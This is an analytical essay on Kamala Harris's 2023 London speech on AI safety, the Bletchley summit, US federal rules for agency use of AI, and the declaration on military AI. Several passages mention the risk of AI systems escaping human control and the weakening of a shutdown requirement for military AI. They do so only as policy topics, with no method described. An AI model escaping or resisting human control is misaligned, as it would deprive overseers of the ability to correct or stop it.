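# Kamala Harris's London speech on AI and the US announcements of 1 November 2023

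## The speech and its argument about what AI safety means

On 1 November 2023 Kamala Harris, then Vice President of the United States, gave a 16-minute speech on artificial intelligence at the US Embassy in London. The AI Safety Summit opened the same day at Bletchley Park, about 50 miles to the north. Harris argued that "AI safety" should cover the harm AI already does to people and institutions as well as the dangers it may pose to humanity. She also presented a package of US announcements.

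Two days earlier, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order would require companies to give the government test results on their new models before releasing them, according to Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023). It also called for labels on AI-generated content. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November for around 100 participants. Its subject was frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introductory paper, said the government would concentrate on two risks. One was misuse, for example by someone planning a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, where advanced systems no longer act in line with human values and intentions.

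Harris had worked on AI for some months before the speech. In May 2023 she called in the chief executives of leading AI companies, and 15 companies later made voluntary commitments, such as reporting vulnerabilities in their models and securing the models against bad actors. In July she met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders and, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protecting Americans.

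The White House listed seven initiatives for the London trip: a US AI Safety Institute, draft rules for the US government's use of AI, new endorsements of a declaration on military AI, more than $200 million from ten foundations, a hackathon to build tools against AI-voiced scam calls, a call for international standards on authenticating digital content, and a planned pledge on responsible government use of AI.

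### The argument, premise by premise

Harris began with the dangers that people already called existential because, she said, they could endanger humanity's existence. According to the White House transcript, she named two: cyberattacks on a scale nobody had seen before and AI-formulated bioweapons "that could endanger the lives of millions".

An existential risk usually means one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. A weapon that killed millions would cause one of the worst disasters in history but still leave billions of people alive. To be an existential risk, it would have to be something like a pathogen that nobody could contain. Harris may have meant that kind of weapon, but she did not say so.

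Her second premise was that other threats are causing harm now and "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples, each as a question. She first asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Her other examples were a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a flood of AI-enabled disinformation that leaves people around the world unable to tell fact from fiction, which she called existential for democracy.

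Harris gave no names, places or dates for the first three examples. For disinformation, she offered a precedent the next day in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023), saying that as a senator she had sat on the Intelligence Committee when it investigated Russia's interference in the 2016 US election. That interference is evidence that a hostile state will try to mislead voters. It is weaker evidence about AI, because 2016 came well before the current generation of tools, and Harris's narrower claim about AI was that it makes fakes harder for people to spot.

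She concluded from these two premises that the definition of AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", by which she meant threats to humanity as a whole as well as to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

The obvious problem is that the argument uses "existential" in two senses. In the first premise it refers to the survival of everyone, and in the second to how a loss looks to the person who suffers it. Losing health cover may be the end of everything for the man who loses it, but it does not follow that his case calls for the same kind of response as a threat to the species. The democracy example falls somewhere in between, because an institution can literally cease to exist and a whole society would suffer for it.

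Harris knew she was stretching the term "existential threats". She told reporters at Bletchley that one should define them "not only by what they may be but who they may harm". There is nothing wrong with openly proposing a new definition. But existential threats in the old sense were considered urgent because they might kill everybody, and threats that fit only the new definition don't automatically warrant the same urgency.

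Harris's conclusion that leaders must deal with both present and possible future harms mostly holds without the word "existential". Near the start of the speech, she said that leaders have a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to see that AI develops in a way that protects the public from potential harm. Since some harm is happening now and some could be catastrophic later, that duty covers both. The wrongly imprisoned father in her example has a claim on his government whether or not anyone calls his case existential.

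This does not show that both duties belong under one name, or how to divide effort between them. A government could owe the father a remedy through its courts and its rules for the police, owe everyone a defence against engineered pathogens through different offices, and call only the second duty AI safety. The name matters in practice because governments hold summits and set up institutes under it. On priorities, Harris said only that "we must manage all these dangers", which is hard to disagree with but does not help an official decide how to divide a budget.

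### The missing risk

Both of Harris's catastrophic examples were cases of misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. She never mentioned that AI systems might escape human control, which many researchers regard as the central existential risk. The summit's organisers gave that risk its own roundtable, as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) record.

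In 2023, a politician might understandably have left out the risk of losing control of AI. Michael Frank reported in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that delegates at Bletchley considered existing systems "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk. They were worried about later systems. Two leading OpenAI researchers had written that July that nobody had a solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI. By September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, was telling AFP that humanity was already "losing control" of the technology (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026).

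Harris's definition plainly includes loss of control among "threats to humanity as a whole", but none of her examples involved it. This matters because misuse and loss of control need different remedies. A government can counter misuse by restricting access to dangerous capabilities, but that does little good if the system itself behaves dangerously even when its developer is careful and well-meaning.

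### How far she differed from the summit

On paper, Harris's view of AI safety differed less from the British one than the press coverage suggested, since all four of her examples fit the British definition. The British introductory paper, in a version dated the day before her speech, defined AI safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". It counted accidents as well as deliberate harm, whether the damage was physical, psychological or economic, and whether it fell on one person, an organisation, a country or the whole world.

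Harris and British officials disagreed about what the two-day meeting should cover. The officials thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were best left to domestic policy and to international work already under way, for example at the OECD and the Council of Europe. They did not want to duplicate that work. Harris wanted any discussion of AI safety to include these subjects.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the summit, covers both everyday and frontier risks. The signatories noted risks in areas of daily life including housing, employment, health and justice. They listed fairness, privacy and bias mitigation among the matters to address, and called all of these "critically important". "Safety" is a separate item in that list alongside bias mitigation, a narrower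 use of the word than Harris's. The signatories also described "particular safety risks" from frontier AI, including misuse and problems of control, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States therefore signed a document that recognises the full spectrum of risks but sets an agenda for further work only on those from frontier AI.

### Dilution and distraction

People who worry most about catastrophe may object to Harris's wide definition of AI safety. If the term covers every harm from AI, problems with visible victims and organised advocates will tend to crowd out a danger that has not yet killed anyone. In The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023), Angus Colwell argued bluntly that not everything is about civil rights, and that sometimes the issue is that the technology might kill everyone. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public risk assessment, makes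 the philosophical case for keeping attention on such a danger, which is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

That essay partly answered the opposite complaint, which was probably more prominent in 2023. An editorial in *Nature* that year had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that executives talk up the end of civilisation to draw attention away from evidence of current harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the term "frontier model" as a moving target that leaves existing models out of governance. Frank noted that most of the civil society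 groups in town were not invited to the summit and met at the British Library instead. He read Harris's speech as a diplomatic version of their criticism.

Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from AI's immediate harms is partly an empirical question. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One treatment group read five news headlines with short lead texts about existential risk, another read five about immediate harms such as bias, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would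 be.

The existential headlines did what one would expect to fears of existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis predicts that concern about immediate harms should fall at the same time, and in general it did not:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | P-value after correction |
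|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce the drop. Its uncorrected p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true drop of 0.42 looks unlikely. Across the conditions in Study 3, people also rated immediate risks higher than existential ones for both capability and likelihood.

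Hoes and Gilardi's findings are good evidence against the claim that doomsday headlines make ordinary people stop caring about bias or deepfakes. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites them in support of a general rule that concern about one danger from AI seldom comes at the expense of another. A sceptic might reply that the evidence does not stretch that far, and would have a point, because critics of the summit were mostly complaining about governments. Survey respondents can worry about one danger without worrying less about another, but a two-day meeting with 100 seats cannot discuss everything, and the British organisers openly gave up one subject to concentrate on another. This complaint and the dilution complaint are both strongest where time, staff or money is fixed, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure trade-offs of that kind.

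Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer some support for Harris's choice of examples as a way of getting people to listen. They argue that campaigns built on extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Harris's example of a senior who loses his health plan is similar. It may lead people to care about AI policy in general, though they would learn little about bioweapons from it.

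### Reception in London

When Sunak received Harris at Downing Street that afternoon, he called the speech "incredibly significant", according to the transcript in *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting* (2023). Such praise was to be expected from a host, but *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris* (2023), the UK government's account of their talk, lists bias and disinformation among the risks of frontier AI that they discussed. This is closer to her framing than the summit's own papers were.

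Colwell's attack in the Spectator went beyond the complaint about civil rights. He called the speech "14 minutes of waffle" and argued that humans already do everything on Harris's list: they throw pensioners off health plans by accident, imprison the innocent and spread lies. AI is supposed to make up for human error, he wrote, but she talked as if it would introduce errors where there were none. It is fair to ask how AI compares with people, and an algorithm that wrongly ended fewer health plans than clerks did would have that in its favour. But clerks' mistakes do not make a faulty algorithm acceptable, and an error in one widely used program can repeat itself across thousands of cases. Republicans in Washington were less interested in the argument. Their national committee circulated clips of the speech, including her line about AI and the climate crisis (Washington Examiner, 2023).

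Much of the coverage was about whether the Americans had upstaged their host. Some British executives and lawmakers thought so, MacAskill and Coulter (2023) reported in Reuters's *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum'*. Harris had also invited research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy, so some guests might have to leave Bletchley early. Anand Menon, who runs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that the US "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive.

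Both governments denied any friction. A British official told Bloomberg that Washington had given notice of its safety institute months before and that the two sides had planned to time the announcement with the summit, so it probably did not take Britain by surprise. But the contrast in substance was deliberate. Harris's aides told Politico, in a report that the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024) reprints, that she meant to present the American approach as the blueprint for every country, including Britain. The Politico reporters called her remarks on present harms a "gentle rebuke" to the summit. Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the summit, answered that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown". He counted the long-term risks as near-term too, because companies were already training models far more powerful than the current ones.

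### Laws instead of promises, and what Harris has said since

Later in the speech, Harris described the 15 companies' voluntary commitments as a first step. She argued that more was needed because, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, their communities and the stability of democracies. She asked for legislation "that strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation" and promised to work with Congress on AI and privacy protections. She added that existing laws on privacy, transparency and consumer protection already applied to AI companies. Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, written as she became the likely Democratic nominee in 2024, took this passage and her remarks on bioweapons as good news for supporters of regulation.

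Harris's case for statutes has held up, since a president can revoke an executive order alone, as Trump did. Congress has acted on one of her four examples. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, became law on 19 May 2025, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as enacted. In July 2026, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) were still calling for a general law in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*.

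Since leaving office, Harris has kept to the view that safety and innovation go together. At the HumanX conference in March 2025, she called the supposed conflict between them "an absolute false choice", as Tech Brew (2025) reported. She also argued for international rules on AI like those for the sea and for space, according to the organisers' recap. In February 2025, her successor, JD Vance, had told the AI summit in Paris that he did not want "hand-wringing about safety".

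Her list of dangers has since changed. In Seoul on 14 October 2026, she named three existential threats from AI: cybersecurity threats, AI-enabled weapons and systems escaping human control. The first two are close to her examples in London, where she left out the third. In the Reuters report of the event, published in The Straits Times as *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026), "existential" again means large-scale danger. She said the window for safeguards "is shutting" and urged the United States to work with China on international rules, despite their rivalry.

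## Draft rules for the US government's own use of AI

Only one of the seven initiatives that Harris took to London would impose binding requirements. It was a draft memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, and it covered only the government's own use of AI. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, released it for public comment on the day of the speech. The memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, would require every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer and to take a set of precautions, called minimum practices, with any AI that could affect people's rights or safety.

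The draft applied something like Harris's broad idea of AI safety to the daily work of officials. An agency using AI to help decide who received benefits would have to run the same basic checks as one using AI to help run a nuclear reactor, as well as several additional checks.

### Which systems the rules covered

Young defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output serves as a basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on certain interests of a person or community. These were civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; equal opportunity in areas such as education, housing, credit and employment; and access to critical services such as healthcare and government benefits. Safety-impacting AI was AI with the potential to "meaningfully impact" the safety of human life or well-being (including mental health), the environment, critical infrastructure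 (including voting systems), or strategic assets such as classified information.

These broad definitions were open to argument, so OMB tried to settle the common cases in advance with two lists of eleven entries each. The safety list included dams, power grids, vehicles, robots and hazardous chemicals. The rights list included facial matching by law enforcement, asylum decisions, tenant screening, hiring, medical diagnosis, credit scoring and decisions about government benefits. AI that controlled or "meaningfully influenced" a listed activity automatically fell into the corresponding category. An agency's Chief AI Officer could remove a system from the category only with a documented risk assessment of that system in its actual setting, and had to tell OMB within 30 days.

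A listed system therefore stayed under the rules if nobody completed the paperwork to exempt it. The agency had to check each unlisted use against the definitions, but if its staff saw no match, the minimum practices did not apply.

### The minimum practices

An agency with either kind of AI first had to write an impact assessment. The assessment set out the system's purpose and expected benefits, preferably with measurable gains such as shorter waiting times. It also covered how the system might fail, who might suffer if it did, and whether the data behind it suited the task. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

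Agencies then had to test the system in conditions as close as possible to those of real use, so a vendor's good laboratory results would not be enough. An office not directly involved in developing the system had to review the assessment and the test results. An office in the same agency, including the Chief AI Officer's own, could do this "independent" review.

Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it for declining performance and changes in its effect on people. Staff had to review and retest it at least once a year and after any significant modification. If the risks became unacceptable and the agency had no practical way to reduce them, it had to stop using the system as soon as it feasibly could.

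Agencies were to train operators, partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over evidence that contradicts it. For decisions that posed a high risk to rights or safety, agencies were not to let AI act directly without appropriate human consideration. They were also to describe each system in plain language in their public inventories of AI uses, except where law or secrecy prevented it.

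Rights-impacting AI carried further duties:

- **Bias testing.** The agency had to check whether the system relied on protected characteristics such as race, or on stand-ins for them, and whether it performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. If the agency could not adequately reduce such a gap, it was not supposed to use the system. Monitoring for discrimination continued after launch.
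- **Consultation.** The agency had to ask affected groups for their views, where practicable, and consider dropping the system if the response was negative.
- **Notice.** Where practicable, the agency had to tell people when AI had meaningfully influenced a decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and how to contact someone about it. OMB encouraged explanations of the decision but did not require them.
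- **Appeal.** Anyone who wanted to contest the AI's effect on them was to get timely consideration by a human being.
- **Opt-out.** Where practicable, people could choose a human alternative.

The draft gave agencies until 1 August 2024 to put all this in place, for existing systems as well as new ones. After that they had to stop using any AI that did not comply. This was the strongest feature of the draft, because it gave agencies a reason not to delay.

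### Exclusions, extensions and waivers

That sanction had several exceptions. The draft did not apply to AI that was part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices for any of their AI. Research and development was exempt unless the agency used the results in its operations, for example to make decisions about real people. An agency that could not meet the deadline could ask OMB for an extension of "limited and defined duration", with a justification and a plan for complying.

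Waivers were easier to get, since the agency's own Chief AI Officer granted them. The officer had to find in writing that following a practice would weaken protection of people's safety or rights overall, or would seriously obstruct critical agency work. The agency had to notify OMB within 30 days but did not need its approval. A waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI, unless circumstances changed significantly or the officer revoked it.

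Waivers are sensible because a hospital, for example, should not have to switch off a working alarm while it completes a form. But Young also gave the officer who grants them the job of promoting AI, including "advocating within their agency and to the public" for its benefits. That officer's success depends partly on getting AI into use, so they may not be the right person to decide when the safeguards are too burdensome.

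### Harris's four cases under the draft

The draft covered AI that federal agencies develop, use or buy, or that others use on their behalf. On the most natural reading of Harris's examples, none of the four people or groups who caused harm is a federal agency.

The draft would not protect the elderly man who lost his health plan to a faulty algorithm if his insurer was a private company, and it might not protect him even in a public programme. *Request for Comments* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union's response to the draft, describes how Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid benefits for disabled and other residents, and cut some benefits by more than 30 percent without explanation. After litigation, the formula turned out to be a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet that state officials could not explain. The draft would not have covered it because Idaho ran the system, even though the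 federal government helps pay for Medicaid. The spreadsheet might also not have counted as AI, because OMB excluded systems that follow only human-written rules. But if a federal agency used AI to allocate care under public insurance, the man would get notice, an appeal to a human and perhaps an opt-out, and the agency should have tested the algorithm before using it on him.

The draft rules would not, in any version, help the woman in Harris's speech whose partner threatens her with deepfakes, because they apply to federal agencies and her partner is a private individual. OMB later added "replicating a person's likeness or voice without express consent" to the list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting, but that restrains an agency only when it makes the fake.

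Whether the draft would have covered the young father's case depends on who ran the facial recognition. The draft did not cover local police, even if they bought the software with a federal grant. Facial matching by federal law enforcement agencies was on the rights list, and the practices were well suited to this harm. Bias testing might reveal that the software makes more false matches for some groups, and trained operators might treat a match as a lead instead of proof. The ACLU cited a Government Accountability Office report on seven federal law enforcement agencies, all of which had at first used facial recognition without requiring staff training. The father's right to notice would have been weaker than a benefit claimant's, because OMB accepted that investigators might not disclose their use of AI until shortly before trial.

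The draft rules also would not apply to foreign propagandists. The closest item in the draft concerned the opposite danger, a federal agency using AI to block or limit protected speech. OMB encouraged agencies to buy generative AI that can label its output, which might make official material easier to authenticate but would not stop others from making fakes.

The draft was not meant to regulate insurers or local police, so it does poorly as an answer to Harris's examples. OMB can direct federal agencies with a memorandum, but addressing the rest of her examples required the legislation she asked for in the same speech.

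### What the commenters wanted

OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) asked the public eight questions, including whether the lists and the minimum practices were right, and set a deadline of 5 December. OMB received 208 written submissions.

Civil liberties groups mostly liked the practices but worried that agencies would avoid them. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) explains that an agency faced heavy duties if it placed a system in one of the two categories and almost none if it did not, so it had a reason to read the definitions narrowly. EPIC gave the example of software that writes letters to benefit applicants. The software doesn't decide claims, but a letter that arrives late or fails to mention a missing document can still cause someone to lose the benefit. EPIC wanted some basic duties to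 apply to all federal AI, which would give agencies less reason to leave a system out of the categories. It also asked OMB to ban or presume against certain uses, including emotion recognition and one-to-many facial recognition, which searches for one face among many.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another advocacy group, focused on waivers. Its *Request for Comments* (2023) proposed "a strong presumption against issuing waivers", warning that the draft gave agencies an incentive to skip the procedures. CDT based the proposal on administrative law, where courts have refused to let agencies skip rulemaking steps merely by asserting an emergency or citing their own efficiency goals. CDT also doubted that officials could sort systems reliably even in good faith. NASA staff had told their inspector general that they each reported AI according to their own understanding of the term.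 CDT did not ask OMB to remove anything from the lists, and referred it to a submission by the research institute Data & Society for further evidence of the harms behind them.

CDT and the ACLU objected that the draft rules did not cover federal grants. CDT noted that public housing authorities had used federal safety grants to buy surveillance cameras, then used the cameras to monitor and discipline residents. The ACLU also opposed the blanket exclusion of national security systems. It feared that agencies would use the label to shield ordinary policing and immigration work from the rules, and asked OMB to require agencies to identify each system they excluded and explain why.

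Other commenters thought the draft rules were too demanding. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to the submissions, records complaints that the definitions could cover innocuous uses, that notices would overburden agencies and that the August deadline was too tight. Some said that nobody could exhaustively document the training data of very large models, and that trying would expose vendors' trade secrets. One commenter doubted that OMB had the legal power to make agencies stop using AI.

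The text supports the complaint about breadth. Young's list of presumed rights-impacting uses included virtual reality programmes for workplace training. If an agency used an AI-based headset program to teach staff to use a fire extinguisher, it would have had to test the program for demographic disparities and consult affected groups, or have its Chief AI Officer document why not. This work would take time from the few people who could be examining a facial recognition system.

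A deeper objection is that the draft made agencies justify using AI but not going without it. If a tool could halve the wait for a disability payment, each month of assessment also harms people, though they are harder to see than those harmed by a bad algorithm. CDT's suggestion that agencies compare the expected benefit of AI with that of non-AI options would help with this, although CDT made it for a different reason. Such a comparison can show that a purchase is pointless or that the existing process is worse.

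### The final memorandum of March 2024

OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. It extended the deadline by four months, to 1 December 2024, and rejected the civil liberties groups' largest requests. It left out national security systems because the 2023 executive order excluded them from this guidance. That answers the question of OMB's authority but not the ACLU's concern about abuse of the "national security" label. OMB also left out federal grants, though it encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting grant conditions. It declined to ban any use because, it said, agencies already had to stop using AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

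The definitions became narrower. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines AI as rights-impacting if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific individual or entity. The draft had required only "a basis" and had also included communities. Adding "principal" matters for facial recognition because an investigator who combines a match with a witness statement can plausibly deny that the match was a principal basis for the arrest. OMB's list of covered uses still gave some protection, since it included AI that "significantly" influenced the identification of suspects. OMB dropped virtual reality training from the list.

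Chief AI Officers now had to certify every year that each waiver was still valid, and the agency had to publish a summary with the reasons, as far as the law allowed. The same requirements applied to decisions that a listed system did not belong in its category. Officers could not delegate either decision. Extensions could last at most a year and could not be renewed.

Young (2024) strengthened some individual rights and weakened others. It removed the words "where practicable" from the duty to notify people, but limited that duty to adverse decisions. It also added "where practicable" to the duty to provide a human appeal. Agencies no longer had to offer an opt-out from AI that they used solely against fraud or cyberattacks or in criminal investigations, and a Chief AI Officer could waive the opt-out for other uses if it would impose "undue hardship on the agency".

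Agencies had 180 days to publish a plan for complying. The Small Business Administration posted its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), which it last updated on 2 October. A plan shows that an agency had read the rules, but it doesn't show whether the agency followed them.

### The replacement of April 2025

M-24-10 remained in force after Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not itself address what agencies had done under the order. Another order that month began a review of those actions. On 3 April, Trump's OMB director, Russell Vought, rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with memorandum M-25-21.

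Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". This is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, access to services, health and safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. The main duties compare as follows:

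| Duty | Draft, November 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 August 2024 | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Impact assessment and testing before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent review | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the impact assessment |
| Human review during use | At least yearly | At least yearly | Periodic, where feasible |
| Operator training and human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
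| Testing for gaps between demographic groups | Rights-impacting AI | Rights-impacting AI | No separate duty |
| Consultation | Affected groups | Affected communities and the public | A way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice to people harmed | Where practicable | Yes | No |
| Human appeal | Yes | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opt-out | Where practicable | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |

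Brookings saw continuity between the two administrations, and it was right about the basic structure. Agencies still had to assess, test and monitor their riskiest AI, and to stop using it if it did not comply. The grounds for a waiver are almost word for word the same as Young's, and agencies must still publish their waivers. Vought also added a useful requirement for a signature from the person who accepts the risk. Congress deserves part of the credit, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue a memorandum of this kind whoever is president.

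Most of the cuts were to the additional protections for rights, the part of the rules closest to Harris's speech. Vought still required agencies to consider effects on civil rights and to plan against unlawful discrimination, but they no longer had to measure whether a system works worse for one group than another. That measurement is how an agency would find the bias in the case of the father and the facial recognition system. Dropping the notice requirement also weakens the appeal process that remains. A woman who loses a benefit will normally find out, but she has no reason to question the AI if nobody tells her it was involved.

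Agencies also gained more discretion over which systems count. M-24-10 covered a listed use if AI significantly influenced the outcome. Vought's list applies only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so officials must first decide whether it is, which is the hardest question. Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them, but Vought set no figure for either limit. The Federation of American Scientists calls the result a "more flexible, agency-driven model".

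M-24-10's minimum practices had applied for only four months when Vought rescinded them. Agencies then had 365 days to document the new ones, so for up to a year they faced no government-wide deadline for switching off AI that failed the tests.

That deadline passed on 3 April 2026. Agencies must now publish a summary of each waiver, and of each decision that a listed use is not high-impact, or state that they have none. These summaries are the best public check on the system, but they leave out unlisted uses that officials never classed as high-impact, and EPIC's letter-writing software could still be one of these.

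## The declaration on responsible military use of AI

The draft rules for federal agencies did not cover national security systems. The London package addressed armed forces through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a legally non-binding text that the United States drafted and other countries could endorse. It was the package's most developed example of the international norms Harris called for in her speech.

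### What "responsible use" means

Responsible use is the idea that armed forces may develop and use AI, even in weapons, as long as they take precautions such as testing, training and legal review. The approach grew out of the US Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). Supporters of the approach want to make military AI safer rather than prohibit it, and generally think existing international law is adequate.

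Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have criticized the Declaration. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called its first version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The group and many governments want a binding agreement that would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. Diplomats have discussed the subject in Geneva for more than a decade, but the talks work by consensus, so a few opponents, including the United States, can block a treaty.

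The Declaration is also separate from Directive 3000.09, an internal Defense Department policy that applies only to the US military and covers only autonomy in weapons. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under it, autonomous weapons must allow for what the department calls "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

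Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the Declaration's term "military AI capabilities" covers payroll, recruitment and intelligence analysis as well as weapons. Both men advised the Pentagon, and Steene helped to develop the Declaration.

A state that endorses the Declaration says it will carry out ten measures, announce its commitment publicly and release "appropriate information" about what it has done. It also agrees to keep talking to the other endorsing states and to promote the measures elsewhere. These promises are political, and as Steene and Jenks put it, the Declaration neither adds to nor changes a state's obligations under international law. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians, binds a state whether or not it endorses the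 Declaration.

### From twelve points to ten measures

The State Department published the first version on 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI. By late October, no other state had publicly endorsed it. American diplomats then negotiated a revised text, and these are the main differences between Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, which reproduces the February points, and the November version in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*:

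| Subject | February 2023 (twelve points) | November 2023 (ten measures) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | Nothing |
| Care by personnel | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Senior oversight | All high-consequence uses | High-consequence uses, overseen "effectively and appropriately" |
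| Development records | Auditable | Transparent to defence personnel and auditable by them |
| Training | Enough to make context-informed judgments | The same, and to reduce automation bias |
| Shutting systems down | States should build in the ability | An example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Protecting civilians | Legal compliance | Legal compliance, and considering how AI could improve protection |
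| Exports | A subject for further discussion | Nothing |
| Continued discussion | The twelfth point | A closing commitment |

Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, reviewed the changes in an article for the online journal Lawfare, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). He considers them either improvements or very minor, apart from the loss of the nuclear clause. He is right to welcome the mention of automation bias, since an operator who trusts the machine too much is a poor check on it. But two of the changes weaken the text more than he allows. One removed the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which came from Directive 3000.09. American forces still had the directive, but an endorsing state without a similar rule of its own lost the only explicit mention of human judgment over weapons. The other made an off switch, which had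 been a design requirement in February, one possible safeguard among others by November.

In the new version, the commitment to continue discussing and promoting the practices moved to the closing section, where endorsing states promise to "pursue continued discussions" and to engage the rest of the world. Depp mistakenly writes that it was abandoned. The new version did drop the request to discuss how the practices apply to exports of military AI, which would have been useful to countries that buy their systems abroad.

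### The nuclear clause

The February text asked states to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Depp says this provision was removed because some states did not want to appear to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them.

Depp regarded the clause's removal as the most serious loss in the negotiation, but it probably made little practical difference. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same pledge in a joint statement, and the clause could not constrain China or Russia unless they endorsed the Declaration. Keeping it would mostly have added pledges from countries without nuclear weapons.

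Depp suggested pursuing the commitment among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. American officials tried this. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, a senior arms control official, said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and both endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that it was the first time China had made such a statement.

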